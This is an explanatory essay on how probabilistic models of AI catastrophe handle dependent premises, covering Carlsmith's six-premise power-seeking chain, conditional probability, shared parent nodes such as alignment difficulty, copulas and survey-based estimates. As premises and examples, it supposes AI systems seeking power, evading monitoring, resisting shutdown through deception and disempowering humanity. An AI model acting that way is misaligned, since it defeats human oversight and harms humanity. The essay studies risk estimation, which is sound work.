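# Shared causes as parent nodes in probabilistic models of AI catastrophe

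## The premise chain and what a parent node adds

Probabilistic models of AI catastrophe estimate the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does permanent harm to humanity as a whole. There are no past cases to count, so modellers break catastrophe into claims that are easier to judge one at a time. In the simplest design, a premise chain, the modeller lists the premises that must all be true for catastrophe to follow, estimates the probability of each one given that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

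Several premises may depend on the same unknown conditions, such as timelines (when AI of a stated capability arrives), takeoff speed (how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) and alignment difficulty (how hard it is to build capable AI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend). Such a condition is a latent driver, meaning that nobody observes it directly and it changes the probability of several premises at once. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows between them, represents the driver as a parent node with arrows to the premises it affects. Whether adding this node changes the final estimate depends on what the premise probabilities already took into account.

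### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out one of the most widely discussed premise chains. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and their plans rest on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that people will build such systems with faulty objectives and then lose control of them, because power is useful for pursuing almost any objective. He assigns the following probabilities to the premises that lead to catastrophe by 2070; the right-hand column gives their running product.

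| Premise | Probability, given all the premises above it | Probability that it and all those above are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
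| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a premise, such as a laboratory building these systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He is not confident in the total, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end values for the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not update the report's six figures from 2021, so the higher estimate has no breakdown.

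### Marginal and conditional probability

Every figure in the middle column is a conditional probability, the chance that a premise is true given that others are. The marginal probability of a premise is its chance of being true with no other premise assumed. For premise 5, that AI systems disempower humanity, Carlsmith's conditional probability is 40%. His figures imply a marginal probability of about 5%, plus whatever chance there is of reaching disempowerment by a route that misses an earlier premise. The marginal probability is much lower because it also counts worlds where an earlier premise is false, such as those where nobody can build the AI systems and they could hardly disempower anyone.

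The chain rule of probability connects conditional figures to the chance that everything happens. For three premises it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The rule is an identity. It holds however strongly the premises depend on one another, and it makes no assumption of independence. If Carlsmith judged each premise in the light of all the earlier ones, the product is exactly the probability that his beliefs imply, and no correction for correlation is due.

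Using marginal probabilities in place of the conditional ones gives a very different result. Suppose, as a simplification, that no premise can be true unless all those above it are. The right-hand column then lists marginal probabilities, and multiplying its six entries gives about 0.003%, roughly two thousand times too small. A careful reader of the report wouldn't do this, but the mistake is easy to make with a paraphrase. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises under short labels and treats them as unconditional claims, noting that Carlsmith does not. That is harmless for his purpose, which is to dispute the reasons for believing particular premises. But a reader who gave each premise on his list an unconditional probability and multiplied them would be making this mistake.

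Two of Carlsmith's estimates show the effect of conditioning. He gives a 40% probability that alignment is much harder, assuming strong incentives, but 35% in an appendix that compresses the argument into three premises and drops that assumption. He reasons that without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. The 35% must be a weighted average of 40% in the four-fifths of cases with strong incentives and 15% in the rest. The 15% is rough because his figures are round, but it means his probability for premise 3 is more than twice as high if premise 2 is true as if it is false. Even so, using 35% in the six-premise chain by mistake would only lower the total from 5.1% to 4.5%, because strong incentives are likely anyway. Failing to condition causes much larger errors further down the chain, where the forecaster has to assume things he thinks improbable.

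### Why the figures may not be fully conditional

To judge premise 5, a forecaster must imagine a world that Carlsmith gives a 13.5% chance, in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and work out what else is true there. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures to come first as warnings, so in that world people saw the warnings and responded badly. Developers had strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale and made them anyway. The technical problem has probably turned out to be harder than it looked, and competition between developers has probably been fiercer. All of this affects whether humanity recovers. Carlsmith reasons this way in his commentary, where he calls the prospects at that point "dire" and puts disempowerment at 40%, but nobody can tell from the 40% alone whether he adjusted enough for the earlier premises. He acknowledges that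 forecasters may find it hard to imagine updating on those premises, and would then treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its usual name. His *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* starts from an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver imagined the late stages using his old model of Trump, even though winning the first four would have been good evidence against that model. He argues that even people who know they should condition update much less on an imagined surprise than on a real one. According to *Multiple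 stage fallacy*, a more careful write-up of the same case, the 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in advance, and the error was more likely the claim that Trump, having passed four stages, would have at best an even chance at each of the others.

This is one case, and the comparison is imperfect because the markets had months of campaign news as well as the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post doubted that the error is common, and one quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's list of ways cryonics could fail. Kaufman replied, in a note added to the reposted text, that all his figures were already conditional on the earlier steps. Whether a product of stages is too low depends on how its author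 arrived at the figures, and the number of stages reveals little about that.

Forecasts for Carlsmith's own argument give a little more evidence. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) to judge his six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. The group's overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times as high. Weak conditioning would produce a gap in that direction, but so could using medians, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The gap is therefore only weak evidence about how the individual forecasters reasoned.

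In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used the three-premise version and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then said these quick estimates were a bit low, probably because he hadn't properly allowed for the multi-stage problem. That problem explains very little of the gap between 5% and 77%, though. Soares attributes the gap to disagreement about AI itself.

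Splitting an argument into fewer premises leaves less room for such slips. But a single claim can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold, as Carlsmith noted in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. His three-premise version (65%, 35%, 20%) comes to about 4.6%. That is a weak check on the original, since he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

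### A network with three nodes

Forecasters working on a premise chain infer in their heads what else is true, whereas a Bayesian network makes that inference explicit. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, gives the standard definition of a Bayesian network as a directed acyclic graph with a conditional probability table for each variable. The graph consists of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows so that no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Each table lists a variable's probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of each variable's probability given the variables that point to it.

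In a simple diagram, one arrow runs from alignment difficulty to "developers deploy misaligned systems" and another runs from it to "the failure goes uncorrected", meaning that if such systems do harm, people fail to bring them back under control. A node with an arrow into another node is its parent, so alignment difficulty is a shared parent of these two. The tables need five numbers, and the ones below are invented for illustration.

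| Alignment difficulty | Developers deploy misaligned systems | The failure goes uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (probability 50%) | 80% | 70% |
| Easy (probability 50%) | 20% | 10% |

The two premises are conditionally independent given alignment difficulty. If we know that alignment is hard, the chance that a failure goes uncorrected is 70%, and learning that developers have deployed misaligned systems doesn't change it. If we don't know how hard alignment is, learning this raises the chance considerably. Averaged over the two rows, the marginal probabilities are 50% for deployment and 40% for an uncorrected failure. But deployment is four times as likely if alignment is hard, so once it has happened, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the failure goes uncorrected rises from 40% to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. A forecaster using a premise chain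 has to make this update by imagination.

Leaving out an arrow between the two lower nodes is an assumption about the world that may be wrong. Deployed systems that deceive their overseers might make a failure harder to correct, however difficult alignment is. A modeller who believes this should add an arrow from deployment to the uncorrected failure. The uncorrected-failure node would then have two parents, and its probability table would have four entries instead of two.

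The network also makes it easier to see where critics disagree. One critic may accept the 70% and 10% but think alignment is probably easy, while another may think it is hard but expect people to correct failures anyway. In a premise chain, both would give a lower figure for the later premise.

### What the network leaves unchanged

In the example, the probability that both premises are true is 0.5 × 80% × 70% + 0.5 × 20% × 10% = 29%. A premise chain gives the same answer, 50% × 58% = 29%, if the second premise's probability is conditional on the first, so the parent node adds no risk. The 29% looks like an increase only when compared with the 20% that comes from multiplying the two marginal probabilities. The size of that gap depends on how strongly the driver affects the probability of each premise.

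A shared parent can also lower the estimate. Carlsmith points out that systems which fail to do what their users want are not very useful, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that is visibly failing. If hard alignment mostly led to visible failures, the deployment column might be reversed, with 20% in the hard world and 80% in the easy one. The marginal figures would stay the same, but the probability of both premises would drop to 11%, below the 20% obtained by multiplying the marginal figures.

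The most tempting mistake is to add a shared driver to figures that are already conditional. Suppose a modeller receives the two correct chain figures, 50% and 58%, but takes the 58% for a marginal probability. To account for alignment difficulty, the modeller splits it into 88% if alignment is hard and 28% if it is easy, keeping the same 60-point gap as before. The network returns 0.5 × 80% × 88% + 0.5 × 20% × 28% = 38%, but the true answer is 29%. The 58% already reflected the fact that deployment is evidence of hard alignment, so the modeller has counted that evidence twice.

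This error is easy to make with Carlsmith's chain. His 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5 both assume premise 3, that alignment is much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive, so neither figure is an average over worlds where alignment is easy and worlds where it is hard. If each of the six figures is conditional on all the earlier premises, any network consistent with them gives 5.1%, whatever drivers it contains. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds second-order uncertainty to reviewers' figures for his premises, placing a spread of values on each probability to express doubt about it. That is a separate operation and does not show whether the figures were already conditional.

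If the forecaster's figures are only partly conditional, they need correcting, but the figures alone don't show by how much. The modeller has to ask the forecaster how likely alignment is to be hard or easy, and how likely each premise is in each case. These answers imply a set of conditional probabilities, which the modeller can compare with the original figures. If the two sets disagree, the forecaster's estimates are inconsistent, and either set may be wrong.

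## How a shared parent makes premises depend on each other

Premises that share a parent are usually correlated. How strongly depends on how far the driver moves each premise and on how uncertain the driver itself is. An invented example keeps the arithmetic simple. Alignment is either hard or easy, with probability 0.5 (50%) each, and three premises depend on it:

- A: developers deploy misaligned systems.
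- B: monitoring misses the systems' misbehaviour.
- C: people fail to bring the systems back under control.

Each premise has probability 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it is easy, and the three are conditionally independent given alignment difficulty. B and C describe how monitoring and recovery would perform if tested, so they can be true even if A is false.

### One strong driver

If alignment is hard, all three premises hold with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If it is easy, they hold with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Averaged over the two states, the probability that all three hold is 0.26. Each premise has a marginal probability of 0.5, so multiplying the three marginals gives 0.125, less than half the true figure.

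A forecaster who works through the premises in order, updating on alignment difficulty along the way, reaches the same total.

| What the forecaster assumes | Probability that alignment is hard | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | A: 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 | B: 0.68 |
| A and B | 0.94 | C: 0.76 |

The right-hand column multiplies to 0.26. The conditional probabilities rise quickly and then flatten, because a forecaster who has learned A and B is already almost sure that alignment is hard, and learning C adds little. The conditional probability of any further premise of the same kind could never exceed 0.8.

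### The covariance formula

The covariance of two premises is the probability that both are true minus the product of their marginals. For a driver with two states it has a simple form. Let π be the probability that alignment is hard. Let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities of A when alignment is hard and when it is easy, and let b₁ and b₀ be the same for B. Then

P(A and B) = πa₁b₁ + (1−π)a₀b₀

P(A) × P(B) = [πa₁ + (1−π)a₀] × [πb₁ + (1−π)b₀].

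Multiplying out the second line and subtracting it from the first leaves four terms, and each of them contains π(1−π). They collect into

covariance = π(1−π) × (a₁−a₀) × (b₁−b₀).

The two brackets are how far each premise's probability shifts when alignment goes from easy to hard. If the driver doesn't affect one of the premises, the covariance is zero. The factor π(1−π) measures uncertainty about the driver. It peaks at 0.25 when the two states are equally likely and falls to zero as the forecaster becomes sure of one of them, so a driver whose state is known creates no correlation, however strongly it affects the premises.

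In the example, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, which raises the probability that A and B are both true from 0.25 to 0.34. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two premises' standard deviations gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two true-or-false variables. A premise with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 here, so phi is 0.09 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36.

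The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a case with the same structure in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to it. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls seriously ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. The covariance between their illnesses is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.044. Each actor's marginal probability of illness is 0.17, so if the illnesses were independent, both actors would fall ill with probability 0.029. Adding the covariance raises that probability to 0.073.

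That is two and a half times the figure under independence, whereas in the alignment example the joint probability of A and B is only 1.36 times the product of the marginals. Yet phi is lower for the actors, at 0.31. For a given phi, the joint probability rises proportionally more when the events are rare. This matters for arguments about catastrophe because their later premises often have low marginal probabilities.

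### A weak driver, and longer chains

If each premise instead has probability 0.6 when alignment is hard and 0.4 when it is easy, the marginals are still 0.5. The conditional probabilities are now a third as far from the marginals as before, so the covariance falls to a ninth of its earlier value, 0.01, and phi falls to 0.04. The probability of all three premises is 0.14, slightly above the product of the marginals, 0.125. The relative gap widens as premises are added.

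| Number of premises | Product of the marginals | True joint, weak driver | True joint, strong driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.131 |

With six premises, the joint probability is about 8.4 times the product of the marginals under the strong driver and about 1.6 times under the weak one. A modeller who looked at the weak driver's premises in pairs would see correlations of 0.04 and might reasonably ignore them, but the resulting joint probability for all six would be more than a third too low.

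### Drivers that push premises apart

The covariance formula also works with a negative shift. Suppose C has probability 0.2 if alignment is hard and 0.8 if it is easy, perhaps because hard alignment produces early failures that frighten governments into acting, while A and B stay as they were. C's marginal is still 0.5, and the product of the three marginals is still 0.125. But the covariance of C with each of the others is now −0.09, and the probability of all three premises is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08. A forecaster who multiplies probabilities along the chain must use 0.5 for A, 0.68 for B given A, and about 0.24 for C given A and B.

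Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make an argument with this structure in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four layers of safety, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. AI may never become powerful enough because the science is too difficult. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The philosophers point out that technology for preventing accidents strengthens the last layer but makes a ban less likely, since accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban. Better accident prevention therefore makes the premise "there is no ban" more likely and the premise "oversight fails" less likely.

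They also describe a driver that pushes two premises in the same direction. Strategic conflict between people and AI systems makes the systems harder to align and, separately, harder to oversee. When independent drivers have additive effects, the covariances they produce also add, so a positive covariance from one driver can cancel a negative one from another. Two premises may then be uncorrelated even though both depend heavily on the same two unknowns.

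The philosophers already account for this dependence by estimating each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier layers have failed. If each of the four chances is 50%, the chance that all four layers fail is 6.25%.

### Correlation coefficients in place of a driver

A modeller who doesn't want to name a shared cause can assign a phi coefficient to each pair of premises. These coefficients and the marginal probabilities determine how likely both premises in any pair are to be true, but not how likely all three premises are to be true together.

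If premises A, B and C each have a marginal of 0.5 and each pair has a phi of 0.36, as in the strong-driver example, then any two are both true with probability 0.34. The probability that all three are true, t, can still be anything from 0.18 to 0.34. The probability that A and B are true and C is false is 0.34 − t, which can't be negative, so t is at most 0.34. The probability that only A is true is 0.5 − 0.34 − 0.34 + t, or t − 0.18, so t is at least 0.18. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) gives the general form of these equations for three two-valued variables with marginals of 0.5.

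The coefficients narrow the range of t, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 given the marginals alone. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an online estimate of AI risk, handles unknown dependence by assuming the most favourable case. It adds up the chances of the routes to survival as if no two could be open in the same world, which gives the highest chance of survival that the separate figures allow. This bound is useful when the chances are small. Here, each false premise is a route to survival with probability 0.5, so the three sum to 1.5 and the bound shows only that the risk is at least zero.

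A parent with stated probabilities gives a single answer, but different parents can produce the same correlations. The next table lists three versions of the alignment driver. In each, every premise has a marginal probability of 0.5 and every pair of premises has a phi of 0.36.

| Probability that alignment is hard | Each premise if hard | Each premise if easy | All three premises | All six premises |
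|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.236 | 0.08 |

In the top row there is a fairly small chance of a world where nearly everything goes wrong, and in the bottom row there is a large chance of a world where each thing is more likely than not to go wrong. The totals for six premises differ almost threefold between the rows, so two modellers could agree on all six marginals and all fifteen pairwise correlations and still disagree that much about the risk.

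Phi coefficients are also awkward to choose. Suppes, de Barros and Oas point out in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* that three true-or-false variables with marginals of 0.5 cannot all have correlations of −0.5 with one another. Each pair would have different truth values 75% of the time, so an average of 2.25 of the three pairs would disagree, but at most two can disagree at once. A modeller might enter −0.5 for all three pairs without noticing that no joint distribution has those correlations.

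Unequal marginals also limit phi. If one premise has a marginal of 0.95 and another 0.4, phi can't exceed about 0.19, even if the second premise logically implies the first. Someone who reads 0.19 as a weak correlation would miss that it is the strongest these marginals allow. Conditional probability tables avoid both problems, since any entries between 0 and 1 give a consistent set of probabilities.

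### A copula is a parent without a name

Modellers who want a full joint distribution from marginals and correlations often use a copula, a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. Banks and regulators have relied for years on the one-factor Gaussian copula to model companies that default on their debts together. Applied to premises, it works like this. Each premise has a hidden score,

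X = √ρ × S + √(1−ρ) × Y,

where S is a normally distributed (bell-curve) number that all the premises share, Y is another one that belongs to this premise alone, and ρ is the correlation between any two premises' scores. The premise is true if its score exceeds a threshold c, which the modeller sets so as to produce the right marginal.

Once S is known, the only randomness left is in each premise's own Y. The Ys are independent, so the premises are conditionally independent given S, and each is true with probability Φ((√ρ × S − c) ÷ √(1−ρ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S is therefore a shared parent with infinitely many states, and this expression is each premise's conditional probability table. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) derives the copula from borrowers who are independent given a common factor. *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula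 Models* (2016) proves that any standard factor model can be rewritten as a factor copula. A modeller who picks this one-factor copula to avoid positing a common driver still assumes one, and also assumes that it is normally distributed.

The correlation ρ between scores differs from phi. Statisticians call it the tetrachoric correlation when they estimate it from yes-or-no data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates it for pairs of test questions, assuming that each right or wrong answer reflects a hidden continuous variable crossing a threshold. For premises with marginals of 0.5, a phi of 0.36 corresponds to a ρ of 0.54. Entering 0.36 as ρ by mistake gives a phi of only 0.23, and a probability of 0.21 that all three premises are true instead of the intended 0.26.

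With ρ set correctly at 0.54, the copula gives a probability of 0.26 that three premises all hold, the same as the two-state driver. For six premises, the copula gives about 0.16 and the two-state driver gives 0.13. The two models have the same marginal and pairwise probabilities, so this difference comes entirely from the shape of the parent's distribution.

Credit markets offer some evidence on how much that shape can matter. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) describes how traders priced insurance against defaults in a standard pool of 125 companies. They used a Gaussian copula, which has 7,750 pairwise correlations for a pool that size, and set all the correlations equal. On 3 August 2005, no value of that single correlation could reproduce the market price of ten-year insurance on the slice of a European pool's losses between 6% and 9%. The model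 could produce prices from 0.93% to 2.68% a year, and the market price was 0.82%.

One remedy that Brigo and colleagues describe replaces the bell curve with a short list of scenarios, each with its own probability and default rate, chosen to match market prices. The list is an explicit parent with a table, although its states mean nothing beyond their default rates. When fitted to prices from before the 2008 crisis, this model implied a non-negligible chance that a large part of the pool would default together. Brigo and colleagues could tell from market prices that the bell curve was the wrong shape. Nobody has comparable prices for the premises of an argument about AI, so a modeller who uses a Gaussian copula there can't check its shape in this way.

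### Some parent always exists

Correlation between premises does not by itself show that they share a cause. Suppes and Zanotti proved that true-or-false variables have a joint probability distribution if and only if some further variable makes them conditionally independent. A forecaster with coherent beliefs about a set of premises has a joint distribution over them, so a parent that makes them conditionally independent exists for every such set, even if the premises are unrelated.

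For three premises, the proof constructs a parent with eight states, one for each combination of true and false. In the strong-driver example, the state "all true" has probability 0.26, "all false" has 0.26, and each of the six mixed states has 0.08. Once the parent's state is known, every premise is certainly true or certainly false, so learning about one premise adds no information about another, and conditional independence holds trivially.

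A modeller would learn nothing from a parent like this, because its first state is the event that all three premises are true, and giving that state a probability requires already knowing the answer. Suppes and Zanotti write that the parent's "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest, and Suppes and colleagues later added that it has no physical content. Showing that a node accounts for the correlation between premises is therefore no evidence that the node stands for anything, and this applies to the copula's S as well.

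### What gives a parent content

A parent node represents a claim about the world when its states can be defined without referring to the premises. Two people should be able to agree on what "alignment is hard" means before they discuss whether developers will deploy misaligned systems. If it only means "whatever makes deployment and failure more likely", the node is still the artificial parent with a better label. The tainted food in Reichenbach's example meets this condition because it comes before the illnesses and a laboratory could test it without examining either actor.

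Giving the parent few states also helps, because the model can then be wrong about the pattern of correlations. Over six premises, a model with a two-state parent takes 13 numbers, one for the parent's own probability and two for each premise. A full joint distribution takes 63, so a two-state parent cannot represent most joint distributions. The artificial parent, with one state for each combination of true and false premises, needs 64 states and can match any of them. With only three premises the restriction is much looser, since a two-state parent and the full distribution both take seven numbers. Even then, a two-state parent cannot produce two positive correlations and one negative one, because the covariance formula implies that the product of the three covariances is never negative.

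Further assumptions about the parent rule out more cases. Suppes and colleagues show that if two variables have equal marginals, a parent that affects both identically exists only when their correlation isn't negative. With two states, the two shifts in the formula are equal, so their product is a square and can't be negative.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merging the values of a many-valued cause into two groups will not in general preserve conditional independence. Suppose that "hard" in the strong-driver example covers two equally likely cases, very hard, where each premise has probability 0.95, and fairly hard, where each has 0.65. Each premise still has an average probability of 0.8 when alignment is hard, but the probability that all three hold is then 0.566, compared with 0.512 in the two-state model. The overall joint probability is 0.287, compared with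 0.26 in the model. To check for this, a modeller can ask the forecaster whether, given that alignment is hard, learning A would still change the probability of C. If it would, the model needs another state, another driver or an arrow between the premises.

Conditioning on a real common cause sometimes fails to make its effects independent. The same article cites Nancy Cartwright's thought experiment about a factory process that makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it succeeds. Given that the process ran, both appear with probability 0.8, where independence would require 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Even if he is right, premises in an AI argument can easily have this structure, for instance when one deployed system evades monitoring and resists shutdown through the same act of deception. Alignment difficulty would then be a true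 cause of both failures, but they would still be correlated after conditioning on it.

A driver is most useful when we have evidence about its state that doesn't come through the premises. If both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.88, and testing the food could move it close to 0 or 1. For alignment, the equivalent might be experiments on whether a training method produces systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. Suppose the results raised the probability of "hard" from 0.5 to 0.7 in the strong-driver example. That one change would raise every marginal to 0.62 and the joint from 0.26 to 0.36.

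With correlation coefficients, the modeller would have to revise each marginal by hand, and the correlations too. Phi falls from 0.36 to 0.32 after this update, even though alignment still affects the premises in the same way. This is because phi depends partly on how uncertain people are about alignment, so a coefficient estimated today may be wrong once beliefs change.

### The case for coefficients

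Correlation coefficients have the advantage over parent nodes when the modeller knows very little. For six premises, a model with one common correlation needs seven numbers (six marginals and the correlation), while a model with a two-state parent needs 13. Each additional two-state driver that affects all the premises doubles the size of each premise's table, so two drivers need 26 numbers and three need 51. All of these numbers would be guesses, often about combinations of circumstances that the person guessing has never considered, so seven rough guesses may well be better than 51 rougher ones.

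The saving in numbers depends on using the same correlation for every pair of premises. With a separate coefficient for each pair, six premises need 15 correlations and 21 numbers in total, which is more than the two-state parent needs and still doesn't determine the total probability. *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) describes the usual solution, in which a single factor, itself a parent, affects each variable with its own strength. This reduces the correlations to estimate from N(N−1)/2 to N, or from 15 to six here.

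A correlation coefficient also commits the modeller to less than a shared parent does. A positive correlation between A and C is compatible with A causing C, C causing A, or a common cause, the three possibilities Reichenbach listed. Someone may be confident that two premises tend to be true together and have no view about why. That person can express the belief with a coefficient, but drawing arrows from alignment difficulty to both premises would overstate what they know.

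Correlation coefficients are therefore a sensible first check on whether dependence matters. In the Gaussian copula for the three premises, raising ρ from 0 to 0.54 to 1 raises the probability that all three hold from 0.125 to 0.26 to 0.5. If no decision would change across that range, there is little reason to argue about shared causes. Otherwise, the modeller needs to know which part of the range is right, and evidence about a named cause is the more promising way to find out.

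The check needs marginal probabilities as inputs, so it doesn't apply to Carlsmith's conditional figures.

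## The six-premise chain with independent uncertain inputs

A forecaster who gives a premise a 40% chance may have little confidence in that figure, and another forecaster may say 5% or 90%. Two models of Carlsmith's argument represent this second-order uncertainty by giving each premise a spread of probabilities instead of a single figure. In both, the six spreads are independent, so a high value for one premise doesn't make a high value for another more likely. Most of the resulting estimates are lower than the product of six single figures, and one modeler concluded that people had been overestimating the risk. His conclusion depends on which average he reports. The independence of the spreads matters more, because it removes the effect of any cause the premises share.

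### Bates's survey

Alex Bates, an economist who posts as Froolow, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) for a contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI as capable as people at most work). It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its priorities.

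To match the fund's question, Bates removed Carlsmith's 2070 deadline and his premise that building the systems becomes feasible. He added a question about deliberate misuse, which the fund wanted to keep separate. He recruited respondents from three websites whose readers discuss AI risk. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as fully or marginally expert.

| Question, assuming AGI exists and all the statements above are true | All respondents | Experts |
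|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
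| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates calculated the averages in the table by converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1−p), taking the geometric mean (for 42 answers, the 42nd root of the product of the odds) and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives answers very close to 0% or 100% more weight than an ordinary average does.

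He then borrowed a technique from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each question he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single product could combine the views of six different people. About half of the products were below 3%, so Bates claims that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds over all 5,000 products.

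Many of the products are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. In Bates's example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to 1.3%. If the sixth answer is 100%, the product is still 1.3%, whereas six answers of 60% would give 4.7%.

The headline figure of 1.6% depends heavily on the lowest answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates, at a commenter's request, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. Open Philanthropy, another funder, later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

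### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) describes a similar model that Martin, Chrisman and Englander built in Analytica, a visual modelling program. They took the estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his six premises and fitted a logit-normal distribution to each premise. In this distribution the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, so the probability stays between 0 and 1. They matched the width of the curve to the variation among the reviewers' estimates.

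To isolate the effect of the spread, they also centred each distribution on Carlsmith's own figure and widened all six together. With no spread, the output is his 5%. As the spreads widen, the output's median falls to about 0.75% at the widest setting on their plot, while its mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because they hold each input's median fixed, and widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six figures are above 50%, so the means of those four inputs fall. When they hold the input means fixed instead, the output mean doesn't change.

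### Why the median and the mean separate

Suppose, for illustration, that each of six premises independently has a probability of either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. Each premise averages 60%, and six premises fixed at 60% multiply to 4.7%. When the premises vary, the median product is only 2.0%, which comes from three premises at 90% and three at 30% (0.9³ × 0.3³). The mean is still 4.7% because a few combinations have much larger products. One combination in 64 has all six premises at 90%, which gives a product of 53%.

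The mean answers the question of how probable catastrophe is, because an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. A commenter on Bates's essay illustrated this with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with no way to tell which. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which makes 25% overall. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. If a bet pays $80 for a win and loses you $20 otherwise, you would refuse it if you relied on the 9% figure, although accepting is worth $5 on average.

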